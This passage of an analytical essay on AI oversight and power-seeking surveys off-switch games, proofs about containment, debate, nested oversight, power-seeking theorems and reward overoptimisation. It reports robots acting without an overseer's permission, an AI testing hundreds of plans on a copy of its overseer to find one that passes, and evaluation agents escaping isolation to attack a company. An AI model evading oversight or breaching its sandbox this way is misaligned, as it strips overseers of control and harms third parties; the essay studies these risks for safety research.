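20(1 − q)(1 − e) > 10qe

e < 20(1 − q) / (20(1 − q) + 10q).

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Overseer's error rate above which the robot acts |
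|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% |

For a robot with a given amount of doubt, the result passes the approximation test. A robot that is 95 per cent confident gains 1 by waiting for a perfect overseer and about 0.9 by waiting for one who errs 1 per cent of the time.

The claim that *every* such robot will defer doesn't pass, because it is true only if e is exactly zero. At any higher error rate, a confident enough robot will act without permission. If the overseer errs 1 per cent of the time, a robot will do so when it is more than about 99.5 per cent sure. When both the overseer's error rate and the robot's doubt are small, the robot waits only if e is less than about 2(1 − q), so whether it defers depends on the order in which they go to zero.

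Bypassing an unreliable overseer isn't always bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. If the robot's confidence is justified, the human does better on average when the robot acts.

The danger is an overconfident robot. Suppose it is 99.9 per cent sure that its action is good, but actions of this kind are good only 80 per cent of the time, and the overseer errs 1 per cent of the time. The robot acts, and the human gets 4 on average, compared with 7.88 if it had waited. A robot with a perfect overseer would have waited despite its overconfidence, so a merely good overseer may fail to protect people from a robot's misplaced confidence when a perfect one would.

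A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a human who errs less when more is at stake, and who allows the action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

If β is close to zero, the human is nearly perfect, and if β is huge, her choice is close to a coin toss. With β at 5, she blocks an action worth +10 about 12 per cent of the time but allows one worth −20 only about 2 per cent of the time. Even so, the robot in the example stops waiting once it is more than about 94 per cent sure that the action is good. Confidence also matters in two later papers. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too sure what an irrational human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is boundedly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is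 uncertain.

Designers could make the robot doubt itself more than the evidence warrants. It would then defer more often but be less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The guarantee also requires that asking has no drawback. If each question loses 0.1 by taking up the human's time, waiting for even a perfect overseer gains only 20(1 − q) − 0.1, which is negative once the robot is more than 99.5 per cent sure. In this example, that small loss weakens the guarantee as much as an error rate of 1 per cent.

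### An overseer who knows less than the machine

A human who reasons perfectly may still lack information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine a woman who wants an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the AI doesn't. The AI knows whether its code is for the old version or the new one, but she doesn't. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

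| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the overseer does best to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average result of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the best they can do, so the AI sometimes acts without asking her, even though she never reasons badly and they share the same goals.

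The problem would go away if the AI could tell her which code it had. She would then allow only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss to a rational human who knows everything relevant that it knows. Here a single message would give her that knowledge, but an advanced AI might know far more than it could explain to anyone in time.

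They also show that giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often. With more information, the two may be able to coordinate on a better plan in which the AI sometimes acts alone. The extra information never lowers the average payoff if both play as well as possible, but we can't assume that each step towards a fully informed overseer makes the AI defer more.

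Both games assume that the machine and the human have the same goals. An AI with other goals may have no reason to care whether the overseer would approve, and the overseer has to catch it.

### Proofs that no overseer can be perfect

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that no program could do this perfectly. Their paper attracted wide press coverage when a journal published it in 2021. Suppose that a checker could always tell whether a program will harm people. Someone could take any program T and any input I, and write a new program that

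1. runs T on I without affecting the outside world, and
2. then does something harmful.

The new program harms people only if T eventually stops, so checking it for harm would reveal whether T stops. The checker could do this for every program and input, so it would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

The proof is valid, but it is about checking *every* program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2021) replies that engineers need to check only the programs they plan to run. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add on the Effective Altruism Forum that no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program behaves like a calculator either, yet people make reliable calculators.

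Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that people can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but they think a superintelligence would need the ability to run any program to help with problems like epidemics and climate change. CSER answers that these problems aren't arbitrary, so designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. People could follow the steps of any program with pencil and paper, but they choose what to calculate for a reason.

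Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less reassured, because they think a highly intelligent system would probably be able to simulate any program. They say developers have to show how they will prevent this from making the system unpredictable. They also argue that even a checker for one particular AI may be impossible, because no intelligent system can be certain what it will decide before it has thought the matter through. If a simple checker could predict whether the AI would decide to do harm, the AI could run the checker on itself and learn its decision without that thinking.

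This argument assumes that the checker has to predict the AI's decisions. Suppose an AI controls the heating in a building, and the heating hardware accepts only temperatures between 15 and 25 degrees. People can be sure the AI won't set the heating to 60 degrees, whatever it decides and however complicated its reasons are. Such a limit is much harder to find for an AI that writes software or runs a company, but the argument doesn't show that there isn't one.

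### An overseer who can refuse

An overseer who refuses every program never approves a harmful one. Such an overseer is useless, but the example shows that people can exclude every harmful program despite the halting problem. The halting problem only prevents them from also approving every safe one.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, makes this precise. Let P be the set of safe programs, O the programs that a gatekeeper must approve, and A the programs that it does approve. The gatekeeper needs

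O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

which means that it approves everything it has to and nothing unsafe. Even if no program can decide exactly what belongs to P, there may be a smaller set A that is easy to check. The verifier for eBPF, a system that lets people add small programs to the core of an operating system, works this way. It accepts only programs that it can prove safe and rejects the rest.

A gatekeeper like this will always reject some safe programs. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks each even number greater than 2 and does something forbidden if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. Most people would lose nothing if the gatekeeper rejected it. But if the gatekeeper also rejected most of the programs people needed, they would probably stop using it.

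As with predicting programs, a time limit removes the undecidability, because the gatekeeper can run each program until the limit. But a gatekeeper that is always right can't be much faster than this in the worst case, because a counterpredictive program could run a copy of the gatekeeper and, if the answer arrived before the time limit, do the opposite.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, recommend building AI systems from parts already proved safe. For any model that is certain to stop, they also suggest a filter, a "judge" program that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. Their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), warns that the filter's guarantee may fail when the model runs in a loop as an agent, because the agent may never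 stop and the judge checks only one output at a time. Melo and colleagues propose a limit on the number of steps, after which the system has to reach a final state.

Melo and colleagues' proof that the whole system is safe assumes a perfect overseer for single outputs, and they say that defining the overseer is the main practical difficulty. The filter is only as reliable as the overseer, so if the overseer wrongly approves one harmful output in 1,000, the system does too.

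### Why impossible perfection leaves room for good oversight

The impossibility proof shows that every checker that always answers is wrong about at least one program. It doesn't show that a checker is wrong often, or wrong about any program somebody will actually run. An error rate can get as close to zero as we like without reaching it, just as the ratio of surface area to volume in Norton's growing sphere is never exactly zero.

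Pérez-Acle tested how often simple checks fail by generating 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, watching a program for 8 steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones, 16 steps missed 2.9 per cent, and 32 steps missed 0.2 per cent. Watching for 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. These figures leave out programs whose safety Pérez-Acle couldn't determine, and random programs aren't much like the ones that AI systems write. Still, these results show that a checker can do very well on a problem that is undecidable in general.

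The results were very different for programs written to defeat a particular checker. Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers at eight time limits. The one that ran each program for the full time was always right, but each of the other seven was wrong every time about the program written to defeat it.

An overseer's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide if an AI is looking for mistakes. Suppose that an overseer approves 1 per cent of harmful plans, and an AI can privately test 300 such plans on a copy of the overseer. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one plan passes is

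1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

The AI can then submit only the plan that passes. The overseer could prevent this by keeping the AI from getting a copy, or by changing the checks often enough that old results don't help.

Tests have the same problem. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, point out that a single working attack proves a system unsafe, but no finite list of failed attacks proves it safe. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment that its agents escaped in July 2026 to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents combined several previously unknown flaws to get out. Kang and Kim say that only a proof could rule out every attack. Even a proof leaves some risk, for example if it describes the hardware wrongly.

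No single fixed method can find such a proof for every safe system. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that any given formal verifier fails to certify some acceptable cases once they are complex enough. Again, people need a proof only for the system they plan to run.

Minai (2025) also gives up on perfection, though for reasons that have little to do with the halting problem. In *Bounded Alignment*, he argues that a machine with general intelligence would need creativity and independence, and that these would always enable it to misbehave. He would settle for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone, which is about what we expect from decent people and trained animals. This is a reasonable standard for an AI whose mistakes people can correct, but it can still allow many mistakes. If one decision in a million were unacceptable,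 a system that made ten million decisions a day would make about ten unacceptable ones daily.

### Debate between ideal and limited players

People may be able to judge more with help than alone. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. In one version, debater A splits its claim into smaller claims. Debater B picks one to dispute, A splits that one, and so on until the judge can check what is left. If A splits each claim in two, 20 rounds can reach any one of about a million small claims, and the judge has to check only that one.

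This works well with ideal players, because if A's claim is false, at least one of its parts must be false, and an ideal B always finds it. Irving and colleagues showed that, if both debaters play optimally, a judge with limited time could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long solving them directly would take.

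A real debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and gives an example with two debaters, A and B. Suppose A claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. A quick test shows B that the claim is wrong, but doesn't reveal the factors. A then divides the possible factors, up to the square root of the number, into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but B can't tell which without factoring the number. If B guesses, it picks a true claim 999 times out of 1,000 and loses.

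So the guarantee for ideal players doesn't hold for limited ones under these rules. Even if A is no better at factoring than B, A could still win nearly every time, because A doesn't have to find the false claim.

The 2025 paper changes the rules so that B doesn't have to find it either. B gives each of A's smaller claims a probability of being true. A then has to pick one claim and argue that B's probability for it is too high or too low. In the example, B could say that each range has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the factor. These chances add up to 1, so B can be confident that one of the claims is false without knowing which. If A can't find the factor, A can't show that B's probability is badly wrong for any range.

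Under these rules, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent if the argument is *stable*, meaning the answer doesn't depend on tiny differences in the probabilities. This guarantee covers debaters that could exist, but many real arguments may not be stable. The human judge also still has to decide the last claim, and a mistake there could make the wrong side win.

### Measuring real overseers

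The example of the off switch gave the overseer a single error rate. Real error rates depend on whom the overseer is judging, in the same way that a chess player's results depend on the opponent. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, therefore give overseers and the systems they oversee Elo scores, like those of chess players. In the usual Elo formula, a player with a lead of D points wins with probability

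1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

An overseer 100 points ahead wins about 64 per cent of the time, and one 400 points behind wins about 9 per cent.

Engels and colleagues measured how AI models' scores change with their general ability in four games: Mafia, in which some players hide which side they are on, Debate, Backdoor Code and Wargames. They model the score as flat for systems too weak to play, rising steadily through the middle range, and flat again for systems that have mastered the game. The overseer's score and its opponent's can rise at different rates. If an AI gets better at hiding flaws faster than its overseer gets better at finding them, the overseer's error rate goes up even though it has improved.

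They also study *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Smaller steps make each check easier, but there are more checks that can fail. For example, suppose that the strongest system is 400 points above the first overseer, but that the rules of the game give every overseer an 800-point advantage. If all the checks have to succeed independently, the chance of success is

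one step: 91 per cent

two steps: 94 per cent

four steps: 93 per cent.

If the rules gave overseers no advantage, one step would succeed 9 per cent of the time and two steps only 6 per cent. So nested oversight helps in this example only because each overseer starts with a large advantage. Engels and colleagues work out when nesting succeeds and how many steps are best.

All four are games with definite winners, which makes accuracy easy to measure. Accuracy is harder to measure when nobody knows the right answer, such as when an AI proposes a new drug or writes a long piece of software. Researchers can plant mistakes and count how many the overseer finds, but planted mistakes may be easier to find than those the AI itself makes or hides.

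A company also can't assume that an overseer who did well with one model will do as well with the next. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, meaning it was harder to tell what the model was doing by watching it. In the off-switch example, a robot that is 99 per cent sure would stop deferring to an overseer whose error rate rose from 1 to 3 per cent, even if the robot hadn't become any more confident.

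## Do conclusions about unbounded optimisers hold for bounded ones?

The weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law concerns only what happens as optimisation increases without bound. To judge whether to worry about a particular machine, people need something like the quantitative version, which would specify how much optimisation it takes to cause a disaster and how that amount depends on the goal.

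Kovarik and colleagues illustrate the last step of their argument, that restrictions fail against a strong enough agent, with a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. It could rub out the chalk, damage its cameras so that it can't see the line, turn some of its parts into a second robot, or talk a bystander into helping. Rubbing out chalk takes little power, so the optimisation needed to escape depends on the restriction as well as on the agent. Extinction seems to require far more, since leaving the circle doesn't in itself hurt anyone.

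Kovarik and colleagues also ask what a formal model would have to contain to test their whole argument from flawed goals to extinction. Suppose Bob says that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test his claim, however accurate it is in other ways, while a crude model with a moving Moon might. By the same reasoning, a model that tests the extinction argument must meet these conditions:

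- "Harm" and "happiness" can't be basic features of the model, as they would be if the agent had one button marked "help" and another marked "harm".
- The agent can modify or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes represent human extinction.
- The agent has at least one way round its restrictions, such as working through other agents, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions, or using something its designers didn't know about.

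The model's builders must also be trying to describe reality, and if they want proofs, experts must be able to work out nearly optimal strategies. The real world meets every condition except the one about proofs. Simple decision problems allow proofs but fail most of the other conditions. A model that met every condition might be too complicated to analyse, and experiments might require building the dangerous machine. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the risk could be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not it is real. They allow that the question could be split into parts and studied separately. The best-studied part is whether agents with many different goals would avoid being switched off.

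### Counting the goals that favour staying on

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask what an agent's optimal policy is likely to be when we don't know its goal. Suppose an agent can shut down or stay on, and if it stays on, it can enter room A or room B and remain there. We can assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes in every possible order.

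| Shutdown | Room A | Room B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | stay on |

The agent stays on in four of the six cases. Any three different numbers give the same result, because each ending ranks highest in two of the six orders. With 99 rooms, the agent would stay on in 99 per cent of orders.

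The theorem extends this to more complicated environments. Roughly, suppose the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, meaning the same set with the places relabelled. Then, however we assign the rewards, at least as many rearrangements of them favour the first action as favour the second.

Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power in a state s by how well it could do from then on, averaged over many possible reward functions:

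Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V*(s) is the total reward that the optimal policy collects from s onwards. γ, between 0 and 1, is the value of a reward one step later compared with the same reward now, and E is the average. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2, because it is stuck with a single reward. An agent that can settle in either of two rooms has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards. If it can stay in one room but has to leave the other after each visit, its power is about 0.58 when it is very patient (γ is close to 1).

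The optimal action isn't always the one that gives the most power. You can reach more places from an airport than from a bus stop, but someone who only wants to get to the next village should take the bus. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has an example in which an action that leads to a power of 3/4 is optimal with probability 1/3, while one that leads to a power of 2/3 is optimal with probability 2/3.

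The table also assumes that the agent always reaches the room it chooses. Suppose it does so with probability r and otherwise ends up in the other room, and the rewards are 0, 9 and 10. If shutdown is worth 9, staying on is worth 10r. With r at 0.7, the agent expects only 7 and shuts down, so it stays on in two of the six cases instead of four. The theorem doesn't apply here, because a gamble between two rooms isn't a copy of a certain outcome. If r is above 0.9, the agent stays on in four cases again, so for these rewards the conclusion holds without perfect reliability. But with rewards of 0, 99 and 100, r would have to be above 0.99. As with the overseer's error rate, no level of reliability short of perfection is enough for every set of rewards.

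### From optimal to retargetable

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the agent doesn't have to be optimal. A decision-maker has settings, such as a reward function, that affect its choices. It is *retargetable* from shutdown to other endings if, whenever its settings lead it to shut down, rearranging them leads it to choose something else. If there are always n such rearrangements, and no two of them ever produce the same settings, then at least n times as many settings favour the other endings as favour shutdown.

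Such a decision-maker can be very bad at getting reward. A *satisficer* accepts any ending that is good enough. Suppose one picks at random among the endings worth at least 2. It always stays on in the two rows of the table where shutdown is worth only 1. In the other four rows, shutdown is one of two acceptable endings, so the satisficer stays on half the time. Overall, it stays on two-thirds of the time. Even an agent that always chose the worst ending would stay on in four of the six rows. A program that shuts down regardless of its settings isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

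The theorem can also apply to training, where the setting is the reward function and the result is a trained policy. Turner and Tadepalli use the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which in their analysis has five possible first moves, including "down". A program that takes whichever first move has the highest reward can be retargeted from "down" to each of the other four, so at least four times as many reward functions lead it to one of those as lead it to "down". The theorem requires only that changing the reward in the right way would change the outcome, so it can apply to a realistic training process even though nobody could work out what that process would produce for every reward function.

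Whether this holds for a trained system depends on how capable the system is. The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* gives rewards so rarely that AI systems failed at it for years. If a system dies in the first room whatever reward it is trained on, changing the reward can't retarget it to the treasure further on. Similarly, a ghost usually eats a randomly moving Pac-Man early, so random moves don't lead to all endings equally often. A weak agent may therefore show no tendency to survive even if most goals would favour survival. Turner and Tadepalli expect more powerful training methods to be more retargetable, but they describe the step from there to machines taking power from people as speculation.

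So the counting in the original theorem still holds without an unbounded optimiser. This matters because Turner said, after his exchange with Richard Ngo, that he regretted relying on optimal policies. But there is now less reason to assume that an agent wants what its designers rewarded. Turner and Tadepalli say that reward changes a policy during training but does not necessarily become its goal. Neither result shows how likely designers are to choose each of the reward functions included in its count.

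### Thorstad's five challenges

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) raises five challenges to such theorems, most of which would apply even if every AI were a perfect optimiser. Thorstad says that the argument for existential risk needs a claim he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue some things, such as power, so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too.

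Thorstad calls one problem *premise shifting*. The theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which are not the same as disempowering humanity. An agent has more power in Turner's sense when it is better placed to achieve its goals, and Thorstad points out that those goals could include saving the whales.

*Designer neutrality* means that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the AI. Thorstad illustrates this with a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent can use up resources in one region of the universe to improve another. If the agent values each unit of improvement at 1 where humans live and at 3 elsewhere, it will strip the human region, because each transfer loses 1 and gains 3. But if its designers had set the value of the human region at 5, it would move resources in the other direction. A defender can reply that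 nobody knows how to give a real AI the right values. This may well be true, but it is a claim about how hard alignment is, which the theorem doesn't establish.

The problem of *threat durability* is that a simple change might remove the danger. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If there are 98 dreams and two rooms, a dream ranks first in 98 per cent of the possible orders, so by the same reasoning most agents would enter Dreamland. We could then make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a clever agent would see that the dreams are all much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, which also weakens the argument that it will avoid shutdown.

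This seems to be the strongest objection, and it applies to retargetable agents as much as to optimal ones. To answer it, someone would have to explain which differences between outcomes a trained agent is likely to care about. The count could then leave out trivial differences, but the argument would no longer work for an agent we know nothing about.

Thorstad's remaining objection to the step from theorem to catastrophe, *amorality*, is that the theorems leave out moral understanding and motivation. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour one of the three harmful options, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. In his 2026 paper, Thorstad makes the related point that an agent acts on the values it has, so what it would do with different values matters only if it could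 easily have had them. That depends on how much the goals produced by training vary, which neither theorem addresses.

### Wise fools

The remaining challenge, which Thorstad calls the *wise fool problem*, does concern how ideal the agent is. He objects that the models treat AI systems as wise enough to overpower humanity, yet too foolish to think about whether they should. On this objection, the models idealise the agent selectively, making its planning perfect but keeping its values as simple as a list of scores.

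Every model leaves something out, so the objection succeeds only if the missing part would change the conclusion. Thorstad thinks it might, because a more sophisticated agent could consider the reasons for and against shutting down in many ways that a table of rewards doesn't represent. Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis will reply that an agent can understand those reasons perfectly and still not care about them. The work on retargetability also weakens the objection, since it covers even satisficers, which don't have to be very wise. But it doesn't show that a satisficer could defeat humanity, so the risk argument still has to explain where that ability would come from.

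Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that even fairly old models don't take such instructions literally in conversation, but weaker evidence about what a model would do over a long task in which a score depended on the result. His 2026 paper no longer lists the wise fool problem as a separate challenge.

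### Nearly absolute power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the idea that many goals give an agent reason to seek power. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If a new position widens that range in every direction, every agent that maximises expected utility and prefers some outcomes to others will accept at least a small risk to get it.

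Most real choices open some options and close others, so it may be impossible to say which position gives more power. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one of them, and the other two are then equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that likes two of the outcomes and hates the third gets something it likes with certainty in A and with probability 4/5 in B, so it prefers A. An agent that likes only one outcome gets it with probability 1/2 in A and 3/5 in B, so it prefers B. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

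Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception, because no agent could do better with anything else. It is almost certainly unattainable, but Tarsney argues that *nearly* absolute power would be nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes smoothly as the agent's options change. Suppose an agent's present prospects are worth 0.6, absolute power is worth 1, and a failed attempt is worth 0. The agent will try to seize power if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If it can get only nearly absolute power, worth 0.98, the threshold rises to about 61 per cent.

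This part of the argument passes the approximation test, but only for one idealisation. Tarsney's agent has imperfect power but still maximises expected utility perfectly, so the result doesn't establish how an agent that often miscalculates would behave. The result also depends heavily on the agent's prospects. If its present position were worth 0.95, it would need about a 97 per cent chance of winning power worth 0.98 to make the attempt worthwhile. Tarsney accepts that if future AI systems live among many rivals, as powerful people do now, we may be able to predict little about their behaviour from the attraction of power. He also doesn't claim that we should treat their goals as random.

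### When more optimisation does harm

The power-seeking theorems don't specify how much optimisation is too much. Researchers have studied this more directly by examining what happens when a system optimises an imperfect measure. The standard early experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

Companies often train a *reward model* to predict how people would rate a chatbot's answers, and then train the chatbot to get high scores from it. Collecting human ratings for every test would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues let one large reward model stand in for people and trained other reward models to imitate it. They then optimised answers against an imitation and checked them with the original. The original's score rose at first and then fell, even as the imitation's score continued to rise. When they simply chose the best of many answers,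 the original's score roughly followed the formula

score = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the chatbot would ordinarily say, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 2 and β is 0.5, the score is 1.5 when d is 1, reaches its peak of 2 when d is 2, and is back to zero when d is 4. Larger imitations could take more optimisation before the score fell. So optimising too hard is a problem for ordinary systems too, and it happens at a point that people can measure.

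More optimisation doesn't always do harm, though. Suppose a designer compares a number of plans and picks the one with the highest score. The plans' real usefulness follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each score includes a random error of the same size. On average, half of a high score is then real. Now suppose instead that one plan in 10,000 also exploits a bug that gives it an enormous score, although it is no more useful than an average plan. The chosen plan's average usefulness is:

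| Plans compared | Ordinary errors only | With the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

Searching harder always helps when the errors are ordinary, but with the bug it helps only until the designer has compared about a thousand plans. After that, the search becomes increasingly likely to find the bug. Someone who had tested only small searches would have no warning of this, while someone who considered only an unlimited search would conclude that searching is useless, even though comparing 100 plans works very well.

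Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a more general version of this contrast in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They considered training that penalises a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If very large errors in the reward are extremely rare, relaxing the penalty can make the model as useful as we like. If large errors are more common, some policies get arbitrarily high rewards while being no more useful than the original model. Large errors seemed to be rare enough in the reward models they tested, but they warned that this might not be true of future rewards.

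These results support only one part of the extinction argument, the claim that a flawed goal becomes more of a problem under stronger optimisation. In the table, the chosen plan is at worst no better than average. For extinction to follow, the plans with the highest scores would have to be dangerous as well as useless, and the agent would have to be able to carry them out.

### Bounded agents in 2026

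Current AI systems are far from optimal but can do much longer tasks than they could a year or two ago. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50 per cent of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave figures of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and said its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

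An agent that fails half the time at such tasks isn't an unbounded optimiser. But longer horizons make the work on retargetability more relevant, because an agent that can carry out long plans can reach more of the outcomes it might aim for, though we can't infer its goals from the length of its horizon.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence about conduct. METR reported the following month that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

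This fits the idea that agents with a narrow goal will look for information, access and help, and it supports Kovarik and colleagues' claim that agents can get round restrictions. These agents did so with quite limited abilities. Their behaviour is also a reason not to rely too much on conversations like the one with GPT-4o, since a model that can explain why breaking into a company's computers is wrong may still do it when a score is at stake.

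But there are simpler explanations than a general drive for power. The evaluation tested hacking, so the agents were already looking for weaknesses in computer systems. If training had often rewarded them for finding unexpected ways to succeed, they might have learned to investigate anything that could affect their score. Some may have joined because they read messages suggesting it. None of these explanations requires a goal that lasts beyond the test. An optimal agent that wanted long-term power would probably have avoided a large attack that its developers were likely to discover.

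Both explanations could be partly right, and one incident can't settle how much each contributes. Retargetability suggests a test. Researchers could give similar agents many unrelated tasks in a secure simulation, change what earns a high score, and see whether the agents still try to gain access they weren't given. If they did so even when the access didn't help with the task, that would be evidence of a general tendency to seek power. If they stopped once the task no longer involved hacking, or once they knew exactly how the scorer worked, a narrower habit would be the better explanation.
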